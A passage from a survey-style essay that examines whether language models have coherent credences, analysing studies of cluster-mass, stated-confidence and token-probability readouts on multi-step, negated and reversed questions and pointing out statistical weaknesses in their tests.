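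They also point out that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from the wording of the questions.

Grouping therefore answers only part of the objection. A semantic cluster, taken together with its question, picks out a proposition, and the cluster's total probability no longer depends on how the model divides it among synonyms. But that total is still the probability that the model will *assert* the proposition. We need a separate argument to show that it also measures how strongly the model believes the proposition.

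Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, since many of them want models to report their uncertainty honestly, which presupposes that models have uncertainty to report. They think the best case that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is an inference to the best explanation. A model can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. Credences about the layout would explain this ability, but statistical patterns in language might also explain it. Small separate networks called probes can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the model contains information about truth, but not that it stores a degree of belief for each proposition. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences but that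 the evidence is inconclusive.

Even if the credences exist, the usual methods might not measure them. A stated percentage is one random draw from several that the model could have given. Sampled answers depend on the temperature and on rules such as *top-p* sampling, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no such limit, because those settings preserve the distribution that training produced. Matta and colleagues instead used a temperature of 0.5. Sampled answers could in principle reveal credences with the settings Keeling and Street suggest, but they know of no mechanism that would make this reliable.

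### A best guess is not a probability

Wagner and Abend (2025) give a reason to expect that a language model's answer probabilities won't fit together across logically related questions in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their example is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A program that continues stories about coin tosses should write "heads" as often as human writers do, whatever the coin's bias. A program that has to predict a toss should answer "heads" every time, which makes it right 70% of the time. If it answered "heads" in only 70% of its replies, it would be right 58% of the time. A program that has to report the chance of heads should write "0.7".

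The stages of training push a model towards different items on this list. Pretraining rewards the model for matching its training text. Training on examples of good replies moves it towards the distribution of those replies. Reinforcement learning scores replies one at a time, so the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best reply. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. When a tuned model gives its answers more probability than their accuracy warrants, researchers tend to call this a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to expect the probabilities to match the accuracy.

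Their argument implies, though they do not say so, that a model with coherent credences can fail a coherence test. Suppose a model has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in 1869, 1859 and 1861 as the year the Suez Canal opened. These credences are coherent. If the model always gives its best guess, it answers "1869" to the open question. Asked whether the canal opened before 1865, it answers "yes", because the two earlier years have a total credence of 0.6. Both answers have a cluster mass of 1, yet they can't both be true. A bettor who sells half a ticket on each collects 1 and pays out at most 0.5, so the arbitrage profit, measured per unit staked, is 0.5. The model fails the test badly because it answers each question as accurately as it can.

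The case for coherence is more complicated in models tuned for truthfulness. Under the Brier score, someone who thinks the chance of heads is 0.7 expects to do better by reporting 0.7 than by reporting 1. If each reply is instead marked right or wrong, she expects to do best by always saying "heads". The accuracy argument may therefore give a tuned model reason to have coherent credences, but the tuning stops the model's answer frequencies from measuring them.

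Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability, since the accurate reply is then the probability itself. The abstract of the conference version, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, overstates the case by calling this "the only theoretically sound method". The preprint allows an exception for a separately trained probability estimator, and the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models shows that cluster masses can be informative before tuning. Sampled answers from tuned models also vary, so these models do not just repeat their best guess. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but regard this as a weakness of the models that better training could remove.

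### Beliefs as explanations of choices

The doubts so far are about whether a number matches some inner state. *Interpretationism* is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its actions well enough. Keeling and Street think most researchers mean something stronger, a state that causes behaviour, so a successful prediction would show that the numbers are useful but would not remove all their doubts.

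In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, and finding the causes of fever and of crying in children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. Each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and in another it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions.

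Their main test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the outcome when it decides. A doctor who gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of illness, but mostly treats the group that turns out to be ill, evidently knew something that her estimate left out. If a model's stated probability leaves nothing out, the true diagnosis should not help predict the model's decision once that probability is known. It did help, to a statistically significant degree, in all 16 combinations of model and task. In a separate measurement of the effect's size, adding the true diagnosis reduced the error in predicting decisions by less than 1% in some combinations and by 23% in the worst.

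The models did better on another test. As the stated probability of a condition rises, a rational agent should become more inclined to diagnose it than to rule it out. Only one of the 16 combinations, Llama on diabetes, significantly violated this pattern, though decisions to defer were less orderly.

Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability. They compared the stated probability of a condition with the probability they got by averaging over the possible values of a hidden patient attribute. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a conventional statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models whose probabilities fitted their decisions well did not consistently do better on this check, so a violation of the axioms does not by itself show that a model's stated probabilities are unrelated to its decisions.

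Passing the main test is also limited evidence, because an agent that picks its actions at random and states random probabilities passes it. Yamin and colleagues say that their methods can refute a claim about beliefs but cannot prove one.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each response as a noisy measurement of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They gave a range of models 16 requests about each case, including requests for probabilities, yes/no decisions and bets. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some responses predicted the others well, ranking pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is the best evidence so far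 that attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. But the method infers a separate number for each event, so it shows that a model's responses about *one* event fit together. It doesn't test whether the numbers for logically related events obey the laws of probability.

### How much incoherence a believer can show

If belief required perfect coherence, people would have no beliefs. Yamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half the subjects failed to keep the same beliefs when the rewards changed. Herrmann and Levinstein regard coherence as a matter of degree and think people are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. The same standard should apply to models.

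The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held, however, that one can't attribute beliefs to anyone whose attitudes don't largely fit together. If a model gave 0.9 to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and 0.1 to "the dog is to the left of the cup", we would have no good way to say what it believes about their positions. None of these authors says exactly how much coherence is required. Probabilities for a statement and its negation that add up to 1.05 are well within the human range, but it is hard to interpret a model as having beliefs if it nearly always affirms both.

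Coherence is not sufficient for belief either. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an internal representation of what most Westerners believe could pass coherence tests without being the model's own view. They therefore also ask that a representation be accurate where the model should know the answer, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes.

Human failures show that one can have credences and still give incoherent answers, but they don't make incoherence acceptable. Hofweber and colleagues hold that people ought to be coherent even when they aren't. They also point out that people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while models learn from internet text, which contains many. Even when a model's errors resemble human ones, they could come from imitating what people write.

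### What to conclude from a failed test

A model might fail a coherence test because it has no credences, because its credences conflict, or because the readout distorts coherent credences. Other evidence can help distinguish these explanations. If the model's cluster masses conflicted but its stated probabilities for the same questions were coherent and predicted its decisions, the cluster masses would probably be a poor readout. If all the readouts gave similar conflicting numbers and the model acted on them, for example by paying 0.65 for a ticket on $A$ in one conversation and 0.55 for a ticket on "not $A$" in another, conflicting credences would be the better explanation. It is hardest to establish that the model has no credences. That explanation would gain support if no single number predicted the model's responses to different requests about the same event, but a better method might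 still find one.

Users can object to incoherent probabilities whether or not the model believes anything, because such numbers can mislead them. Suppose medical software gives a patient a 0.7 chance of having a disease and, in answer to a separate query, a 0.6 chance of not having it. A clinic that treats anyone whose chance of disease is above 0.65, and discharges anyone whose chance of being healthy is above 0.55, would have to both treat and discharge this patient.

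This objection applies only when someone uses the numbers as probabilities. An editor who checks answers in order of cluster mass, starting with the lowest, needs a good ranking, which incoherent numbers can provide.

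## Sampled answers to a question and its subquestions

Matta and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether cluster masses fit together, by sampling answers to two-step questions and to their subquestions. They took the questions from *MuSiQue* (2021), a collection that joins simple questions into harder ones. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first president of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?" According to *ConRAG* (2026), the collection keeps a combination only if nobody could answer the later subquestion without the earlier answer.

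The main experiment used the same Qwen reasoning model as the test of rival answers. The model wrote 16 replies at a temperature of 0.5 to the full question, to the first subquestion, and to the second subquestion with the correct first answer supplied. It also acted as the judge that sorted the replies.

Both tests use three numbers: the largest cluster mass for the full question ($F$), the mass of the correct answer to the first subquestion ($a$), and the largest mass for the second subquestion ($S$). The conjunction test measures $|F-aS|$. The entailment test counts a violation whenever $F>S$, on the reasoning that a question becomes easier when someone supplies the first step. For token probability and verbalized confidence, the model rated each of its sampled answers, and the highest rating replaced the largest mass.

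Matta and colleagues call their cluster masses "SliCK", a name taken from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The original method sorts facts by how well a model knows them. It draws 16 replies for each of ten prompts with different worked examples and counts only those that match the correct answer exactly. Matta and colleagues use one prompt and measure the share of any answer, right or wrong. Only one of their three numbers, $a$, resembles the original measure.

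The average conjunction deviation was 0.257 for cluster mass, 0.268 for token probability and 0.060 for verbalized confidence. Cluster mass violated entailment on 31.0% of questions, and the reported rate for the other readouts was 4.9%. For comparison, a program that always answers 0.5 has a conjunction deviation of 0.25, since $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and never violates entailment. A program that picks each number at random between 0 and 1 has an average deviation of 0.36 and violates entailment half the time.

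### Why stated confidence looks coherent

Verbalized confidence does about four times better than cluster mass on the conjunction test because of *saturation*, the crowding of a readout's values near 0 or 1. A model that states a confidence of 1.0 in all three answers passes both the conjunction and entailment tests, whatever the questions are. The product is $1.0\times1.0=1.0$, so the deviation is zero, and entailment holds because $F$ can't exceed an $S$ of 1.0.

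When these saturated readouts were added up across rival answers to a single question, the totals missed 1 by more than 4 on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar failure on multiple-choice questions, where a model rated each of four options separately. The ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when the answer came from the user.

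Token probability is also saturated, yet its conjunction deviation is as large as cluster mass's. This could be because some of its values are near 0 and others near 1. If "True" has a probability near 1 for the answer to the full question but near 0 for the correct answer to the first subquestion, the deviation is almost 1. One such question in four is enough to raise the average to about 0.25. Saturation makes a readout look coherent on this test only if most of its values are near the same extreme.

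Cluster mass distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the other two readouts did, despite its worse scores. On the short factual questions, a correct answer had a higher cluster mass than an incorrect one 82.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The other two readouts ranked the correct answer higher 55.9% and 59.6% of the time, not much better than chance (50%).

### A coherent believer can fail both tests

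Suppose a model is asked where the architect of a certain library was born. It assigns a credence of 0.9 to Brown being the architect and 0.1 to Dent, the actual architect. It assigns a credence of 1 to Brown having been born in Leeds, and splits its credence about Dent's birthplace equally among York, Hull, Derby and Bath. These credences are coherent. Suppose also that the model's sampled answers follow them exactly.

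The top answer to the full question is Leeds, with a mass of 0.9. The second subquestion asks where Dent was born, and no town gets more than 0.25. These answers fail the entailment test because 0.9 is greater than 0.25. In the conjunction test, the product of 0.1 and 0.25 is 0.025, which differs from 0.9 by 0.875.

Matta and colleagues argue that entailment must hold because, whenever the model's answer to the full question is right, its answer to the second subquestion is also right. But the two answers here are about different people. "Leeds" is right if Brown designed the library and was born there, which has no bearing on whether Dent was born in York. Supplying the answer to the first subquestion makes the question easier for a model that already gave that answer high probability. If the model gave high probability to a different answer, it no longer has a basis for choosing Leeds,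 and its new answer is a guess.

The fault disappears if we apply the full law of total probability to each final answer:

| Final answer | Through Brown | Through Dent | Sum | Credence for the full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| York | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Hull, Derby and Bath have the same figures as York, so the five towns' probabilities add up to 1 and every residual is zero. Researchers could apply this sum to cluster masses, as Potash does to stated probabilities, but they would need another batch of samples for each first answer the model gives.

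Even the existing samples would support a weaker test that coherent credences always pass. For a fixed final answer $y$, let $f_y$ be its mass in the full question and $s_y$ its mass in the second subquestion. The route through the correct first answer contributes $a\,s_y$. All other routes together contribute something between 0 and $1-a$, so

$$a\,s_y\;\le\;f_y\;\le\;a\,s_y+(1-a).$$

When $a$ is 0.1, as in the library example, this excludes very little. But if a model assigned a mass of 0.9 to Dent, and 0.9 to York given that Dent was the architect, York's mass in the full question would have to be between 0.81 and 0.91. A mass of 0.5 would then be incoherent, whatever mass the model assigned to York given other architects.

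Matta and colleagues don't report how often their model preferred a wrong first answer, so readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the 31.0% are real conflicts and how many resemble the library case.

Their descriptions of the entailment test are also inconsistent. The main text compares the full question with the second subquestion, as above, but an appendix compares it with the *first*. Coherent credences can fail that version too. If a model is split evenly between two architects, both born in Leeds, it should give Leeds a probability of 1 but neither architect more than 0.5. The appendix also mentions 1,500 questions, while *ConRAG* counts only 1,252 two-step questions in the collection's validation set, so the sample must include questions from another part of the collection or with more than two steps.

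### What 16 samples can show

Sampling noise adds to the apparent violations. If an answer has a true probability of $p$, an estimate from 16 replies has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/16}$, which reaches 0.125 at $p=0.5$. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of up to 0.18. The entailment test counts any positive difference as a violation, so it treats nine matching replies against eight the same as 16 against two.

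The table gives the chance of an apparent violation for four invented models that all satisfy the inequality, treating each answer as fixed in advance.

| True mass, full question | True mass, second subquestion | Chance of an apparent violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 7% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Noise alone could therefore produce a violation rate of 31.0% if the two true masses were often close together and away from 1. Matta and colleagues write that confidence often falls substantially when they supply the first answer, and noise would not easily explain large falls. Counting the falls greater than 0.36, twice the largest standard error, would show how common such large falls are.

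Sampling noise also affects the conjunction test. Suppose a model's true masses are 0.8 for each step and 0.64 for the full question, so the product rule holds exactly. With 16 replies to each prompt, the average deviation would still be about 0.13, half the reported figure.

Choosing the largest cluster after sampling creates a bias too. If four answers each have a true probability of 0.25, the most frequent one among 16 replies has an average share of 0.38. This bias is greatest when the answers are widely scattered. If answers to the full question are more scattered than answers to the second subquestion, the bias raises $F$ more than $S$ and produces extra violations.

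Matta and colleagues argue that the violations come from the model and not from sampling noise, because inconsistency grew when they used more samples. Across six models, the average spread rose from 0.438 with four replies to 0.508 with 16. But this spread measures differences between paraphrases of one question, so it doesn't directly test conjunction or entailment. It could also have risen because the largest cluster's mass can fall to 0.06 with 16 replies but only to 0.25 with four, which leaves more room for differences. Sampling the same prompt in two separate batches of 16 would be a better check, because any "violation" between the batches must be noise.

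They repeated the tests with other models on smaller sets of questions, and five of these models have results for two-step questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the published standard errors with the formula $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$ for a violation rate $r$ on $n$ questions.

| Model | Conjunction deviation | Entailment violations | Standard error | Implied number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
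| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 | 14.3% | 9.4 points | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.244 | 40.0% | 8.3 points | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.286 | 28.2% | 7.2 points | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.273 | 22.5% | 6.6 points | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.247 | 23.7% | 6.9 points | 38 |

The plan was to use 200 questions per task, but these errors imply between 14 and 40. The lowest violation rate in the table is two questions out of 14. Llama 3 8B has the highest rate, but its 95% interval of roughly 24% to 56% overlaps Gemma's. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the models or to show whether larger ones are more coherent. The table does show apparent violations in models other than Qwen.

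The same Qwen judge sorted every model's answers, so it could have made the same mistake with each model. Testing more models therefore doesn't rule out bias from the judge, although Matta and colleagues say it does. If all 16 replies mean the same thing but the judge puts two in a separate cluster, the largest cluster's mass falls from 1 to 0.875. Entailment appears to fail if this happens only for the second subquestion. A second judge, or a sample of answers sorted by hand, would be a better safeguard.

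### Reasoning, preference training and sure losses

Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step lowered its average conjunction deviation from 0.244 to 0.144. This 41% fall is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that common ways of reducing calibration error leave structural violations unchanged. With about 35 questions, the 0.244 average has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The improvement could also come from the model giving the same answer in nearly every sample, since masses close to 1 pass the test easily, rather than from more coherent credences.

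The evidence on preference training, which rewards replies that people prefer, is weaker. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with 70 billion parameters with Nemotron, a version of it given further preference training. Nemotron's conjunction deviation was 15% worse, a difference of about 0.04, which is roughly one standard error if the comparison used the 39 questions in the table. The original Llama had already gone through preference training, so the comparison measures the effect of adding more. The paper's text gives Llama 3.1 as the starting model, but the calibration figures quoted there are the ones listed for Llama 3.3 in the full results.

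*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou), a companion version of the work, adds a way to train models for coherence. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, uses four types of linked question and penalizes a model when its probabilities allow a Dutch book. The model trained this way was more coherent than one trained with the Brier score, both on the types of question used in training and on others.

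This result makes sense because Brier-score training compares each probability with the correct answer to its own question. It encourages coherence only indirectly, by making the probabilities more accurate. The betting penalty acts directly on conflicts between the probabilities for different questions, and computing it doesn't require the correct answers. If the bets follow the full laws of probability, the coherent believer in the library example would also incur no penalty. But a model could avoid the penalty by becoming dogmatic, so the training also needs some reward for accuracy.

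### Two problems in one prompt

Another way to test the product rule is to ask for both answers in the same reply, which avoids comparing the top answers to separate questions. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 250 pairs of problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, with the two problems in each pair taken from different subjects. They sampled eight replies to each problem and to each pair, using 11 reasoning models. By the product rule, a model that solves one problem in 80% of its replies and an unrelated one in 70% should solve both in 56% of its replies to the pair.

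These shares are cluster masses, because all the correct replies to a problem belong to the same cluster. But the product rule tests performance more than belief. A mathematical problem has the same answer in every possible world, so a perfectly coherent believer would give that answer a credence of 1. A model that solves a problem in 80% of its samples falls short of this, whether or not its shares satisfy the product rule.

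None of the 11 models followed the rule closely. Zhang and colleagues took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and divided the average error by the average size of the sum. For example, if a model's separate accuracies are 0.8 and 0.5, it should solve both problems 40% of the time. If it solves both only 20% of the time, the error is $\ln 0.4-\ln 0.2=0.69$, and dividing by $|\ln 0.4|=0.92$ gives 0.76. The models' values ranged from 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 2.37 for the smallest DeepSeek model. This measure exaggerates errors for models that solve most problems, because the logarithm of an accuracy near 1 is close to 0, so the error is divided by a small number. The value also depends on how one treats pairs that a model never solved in eight attempts, since zero has no logarithm.

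A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters solved 86.8% of the MATH500 problems when given them one at a time, so it should solve about 75% of random pairs. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved only 2.4% of the pairs in a single attempt, citing Zhang and colleagues. In the paper's own experiments, the model solved 32.4% of the pairs at least once in 128 attempts.

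Difficulty with mathematics is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues gave each pair of problems the same 10,240-token limit as a single problem, and the software used different rules to extract paired answers. The prompts also lacked the formatting that chat models normally receive. A failure of the product rule under these conditions shows that answer shares depend on how researchers present the questions, but it is poor evidence that the model's credences conflict.

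The same experiments suggest that such effects can be strong. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem of a pair 36.2% of the time with no information about the first, and 57.2% of the time when the prompt included the answer to the first. The problems were unrelated, so that answer should not have helped. Liu and colleagues caution that the two prompts also had different instructions, which may explain the improvement.

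They also show how repeated sampling can create a false violation. Suppose a model solves each of two unrelated problems half the time and both together a quarter of the time, as the product rule requires. In four attempts, it has a 94% chance of solving a given problem at least once. Multiplying the chances for the two problems gives 88%, but the chance that at least one of four joint attempts gets both right is only 68%, because the correct answers may come in different attempts. The product rule applies to the share of replies that are correct, not to the chance that at least one is correct.

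### The compositionality gap

Before any of these tests, researchers had noticed that models could get both steps of a question right and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues named this the *compositionality gap* in 2022. The gap is the share of composed questions that a model gets wrong among those where it gets both steps right. They tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, according to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025).

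Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a certain park. The gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. Reasoning helped less in DeepSeek's models, where the gap was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it.

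These experiments record one answer per prompt, chosen by taking the most likely token at each step, and don't measure probabilities. A model with coherent probabilities can also show a gap, answering both subquestions correctly but the full question incorrectly. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct architect, who it knows was born in York, and 0.3 to each of two others, who it knows were born in Leeds. Its most probable answer to each subquestion is correct, but its most probable answer to the full question is Leeds, with a probability of 0.6. This can't happen if the correct answers to the two subquestions each have a probability above 0.71, because their product is then above 0.5 and the correct final answer must be the most probable one.

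Some of the errors clearly have another cause. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes three small models that knew almost every separate fact in 20 two-step chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the composed questions correctly on the first wording. They typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Doubt about the first step can't produce that mistake, because Denmark isn't the capital of any country.

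Training may explain part of the gap. In controlled experiments, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found that models recalled single facts almost perfectly but performed at chance when they had to combine two or three. Larger models did no better, which the paper cites as evidence that the cause is pretraining rather than model capacity.

Models can also answer a question correctly while getting one of its subquestions wrong. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two documents, each containing one of the facts it needed. They discarded questions that the tested models could answer with a document missing. When everything was in English, 7% of the correct final answers came with a wrong answer to the first subquestion and a right answer to the second. With Chinese questions and at least one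 document in another language, the share was 33%.

The model evidently used information from the first document that it failed to report when asked for it directly. Meng and colleagues found that this document contributed to the final answer, and that adding others on similar topics sharply reduced accuracy. The conjunction test assumes that a model gets the full question right exactly when it gets both steps right. Sampled answers can violate this assumption even when the final answer depends on the correct first fact.

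Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported results on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. With filler text after the question, a count from 1 to 300, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini got 46% without the filler. A model that needs written reasoning to combine two facts may therefore give conflicting probabilities when it must reply in one word, even if its answers to the same questions agree when it can reason in writing first.

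## Sampled answers to negated and reversed questions, and to yes/no versions

No published study appears to have measured cluster mass on a statement and its negation, or on a one-to-one relation and its converse. Matta and colleagues tested neither. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses a similar method. It samples 20 replies to each of 175 questions and uses a judge to sort the replies into mutually incompatible groups. But it examines one question at a time, so it can't detect conflicts between questions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that count correct answers, collect one reply per question, or measure token probabilities.

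### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that requires "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this with invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. Then they asked new questions in both directions and took the most likely token at each step of the reply.

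| Order in training | Correct, same direction | Correct, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model could score zero accuracy even if the correct answer was almost its most likely one. Berglund and colleagues ruled this out for the name-first facts by showing that, given the description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name. Yet GPT-3 reversed a statement almost perfectly when the prompt contained it, so the model failed at recalling the name from the description rather than at drawing the inference.

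Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child–parent pairs. Given the parent, it named a child in only 33% of cases. These figures can't serve as cluster masses. For the 33% figure, a question counted as a success if at least one of ten sampled replies was right, so the average share of correct replies could be anywhere from 3.3% to 33%. The prompt also asked for any child of the parent, so the relation isn't one-to-one. For GPT-3.5, they averaged the correct share over ten samples, which does estimate the average mass of the correct answer. GPT-3.5 was also much better at naming parents than children, but this comparison is still affected by parents having more than one child.

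In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that current models still do worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except in multiple-choice form. They tested 13 models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight replies to each question at temperature 1. They wrote the questions to have a single correct answer in both directions, and counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered correctly in both. Without reasoning, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled many of the missing facts, especially for reversed questions and obscure subjects.

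Recall of about two thirds of the Wikipedia facts in both directions is far better than GPT-3's near-zero success at reversing invented facts, but the Wikipedia facts may appear in both orders in the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) controls the order in its experiments and, from the results, attributes reversal failures to the order of words in training rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

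A model that answers a question and its reverse equally accurately may still give the two answers different probabilities. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that improve performance on reversed questions by making models predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Its measurements suggest that the models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If so, the way a fact is stored doesn't ensure that its probability is the same in both directions.

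### From an accuracy gap to a probability gap

For a one-to-one relation, the correct answers to a question and its converse should have the same mass. Let $f_i$ and $r_i$ be these two masses for pair $i$, and let $\bar f$ and $\bar r$ be their averages over $n$ pairs. The average violation then has limits:

$$|\bar f-\bar r|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i|f_i-r_i|\;\le\;\min(\bar f+\bar r,\;2-\bar f-\bar r)$$

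If 80% of sampled replies are correct in the first direction and 60% in the second, the average violation is between 0.20 and 0.60. It is 0.20 if the model does at least as well in the first direction as in the second on every pair. It is 0.60 if, for example, the model always answers 40% of the pairs correctly in the first direction only, 20% in the second only, and the remaining 40% in both.

Even the lower limit no longer holds if accuracy counts only the most common answer. Suppose every correct answer has a mass of 0.51 in one direction and 0.49 in the other, and a single wrong answer has the rest. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but each violation is only 0.02. With masses of 1.00 and 0.51, accuracy is 100% in both directions, but each violation is 0.49. Calderon and colleagues calculate the share of correct replies to each question, but they classify facts by whether that share exceeds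 one half. The shares could be used to test cluster mass on converses directly.

An experiment with token probabilities comes closer to testing coherence. By Bayes' rule, for a given parent,

$$P(\text{child}\mid\text{parent})\;\propto\;P(\text{parent}\mid\text{child})\,P(\text{child}).$$

In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick the child of each of 512 people from a list of 64 names. One method scored how probable the parent's name was after each child's name. The other scored how probable each child's name was after the parent's, then corrected for how probable the child's name was on its own. If all these probabilities came from one distribution, both methods would choose the same child. The first method was right for 87.9% of parents and the second for 73.4%. A poor estimate of how probable each child's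 name is on its own could explain part of the difference, but adjusting the correction raised the second method's accuracy only to 74.6%.

### Contradictory answers to negations

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues tested whether models' yes/no answers follow the rules for "not", "and" and "or" in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024). They built the questions from databases of facts and supplied relevant facts in the prompt. A model passes the conjunction test if it accepts "$A$ and $B$" exactly when it accepts both parts, and the disjunction test if it accepts "$A$ or $B$" exactly when it accepts at least one. Existing models were inconsistent, especially on complex queries, and further training on such queries made them more consistent. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an example from this work in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama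 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

These rules are stricter than the laws of probability. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent statements, its credence in their conjunction is 0.49. Giving the more probable answer each time, it accepts both statements and rejects their conjunction, which is coherent but fails the test. Ghosh and colleagues also form their negations by replacing part of a fact with something false. "The canal opened in 1869" and "the canal opened in 1859" can't both be true, but both can be false, so rejecting both is coherent too.

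Even with a true negation, the rate of contradictory answers is not the probability residual. Let $s$ be the mass of "yes" for a statement and $n$ the mass of "yes" for its negation. If one samples a single reply to each independently, the chance of two "yes" answers is $sn$, and the chance of two "no" answers is $(1-s)(1-n)$. Their difference is the residual:

$$sn-(1-s)(1-n)=s+n-1$$

Their *sum* is the contradiction rate, which can be high for a coherent model:

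| "Yes" to statement | "Yes" to negation | Residual | Contradictions between sampled replies | Contradiction between likeliest replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 48% | no |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 10% | no |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | +0.40 | 46% | no |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 51% | yes |

Readers can therefore calculate the average signed residual from a study that sampled replies at random if it reports double "yes" and double "no" answers separately, but not if it reports only a single combined rate.

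Newer models still give contradictory answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of 350 groups of reworded logic problems, but on only 50% of those with one negation inside another. Reasoning helped with nested negation but introduced errors on problems with words such as "all" and "some".

Negation also causes errors in open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

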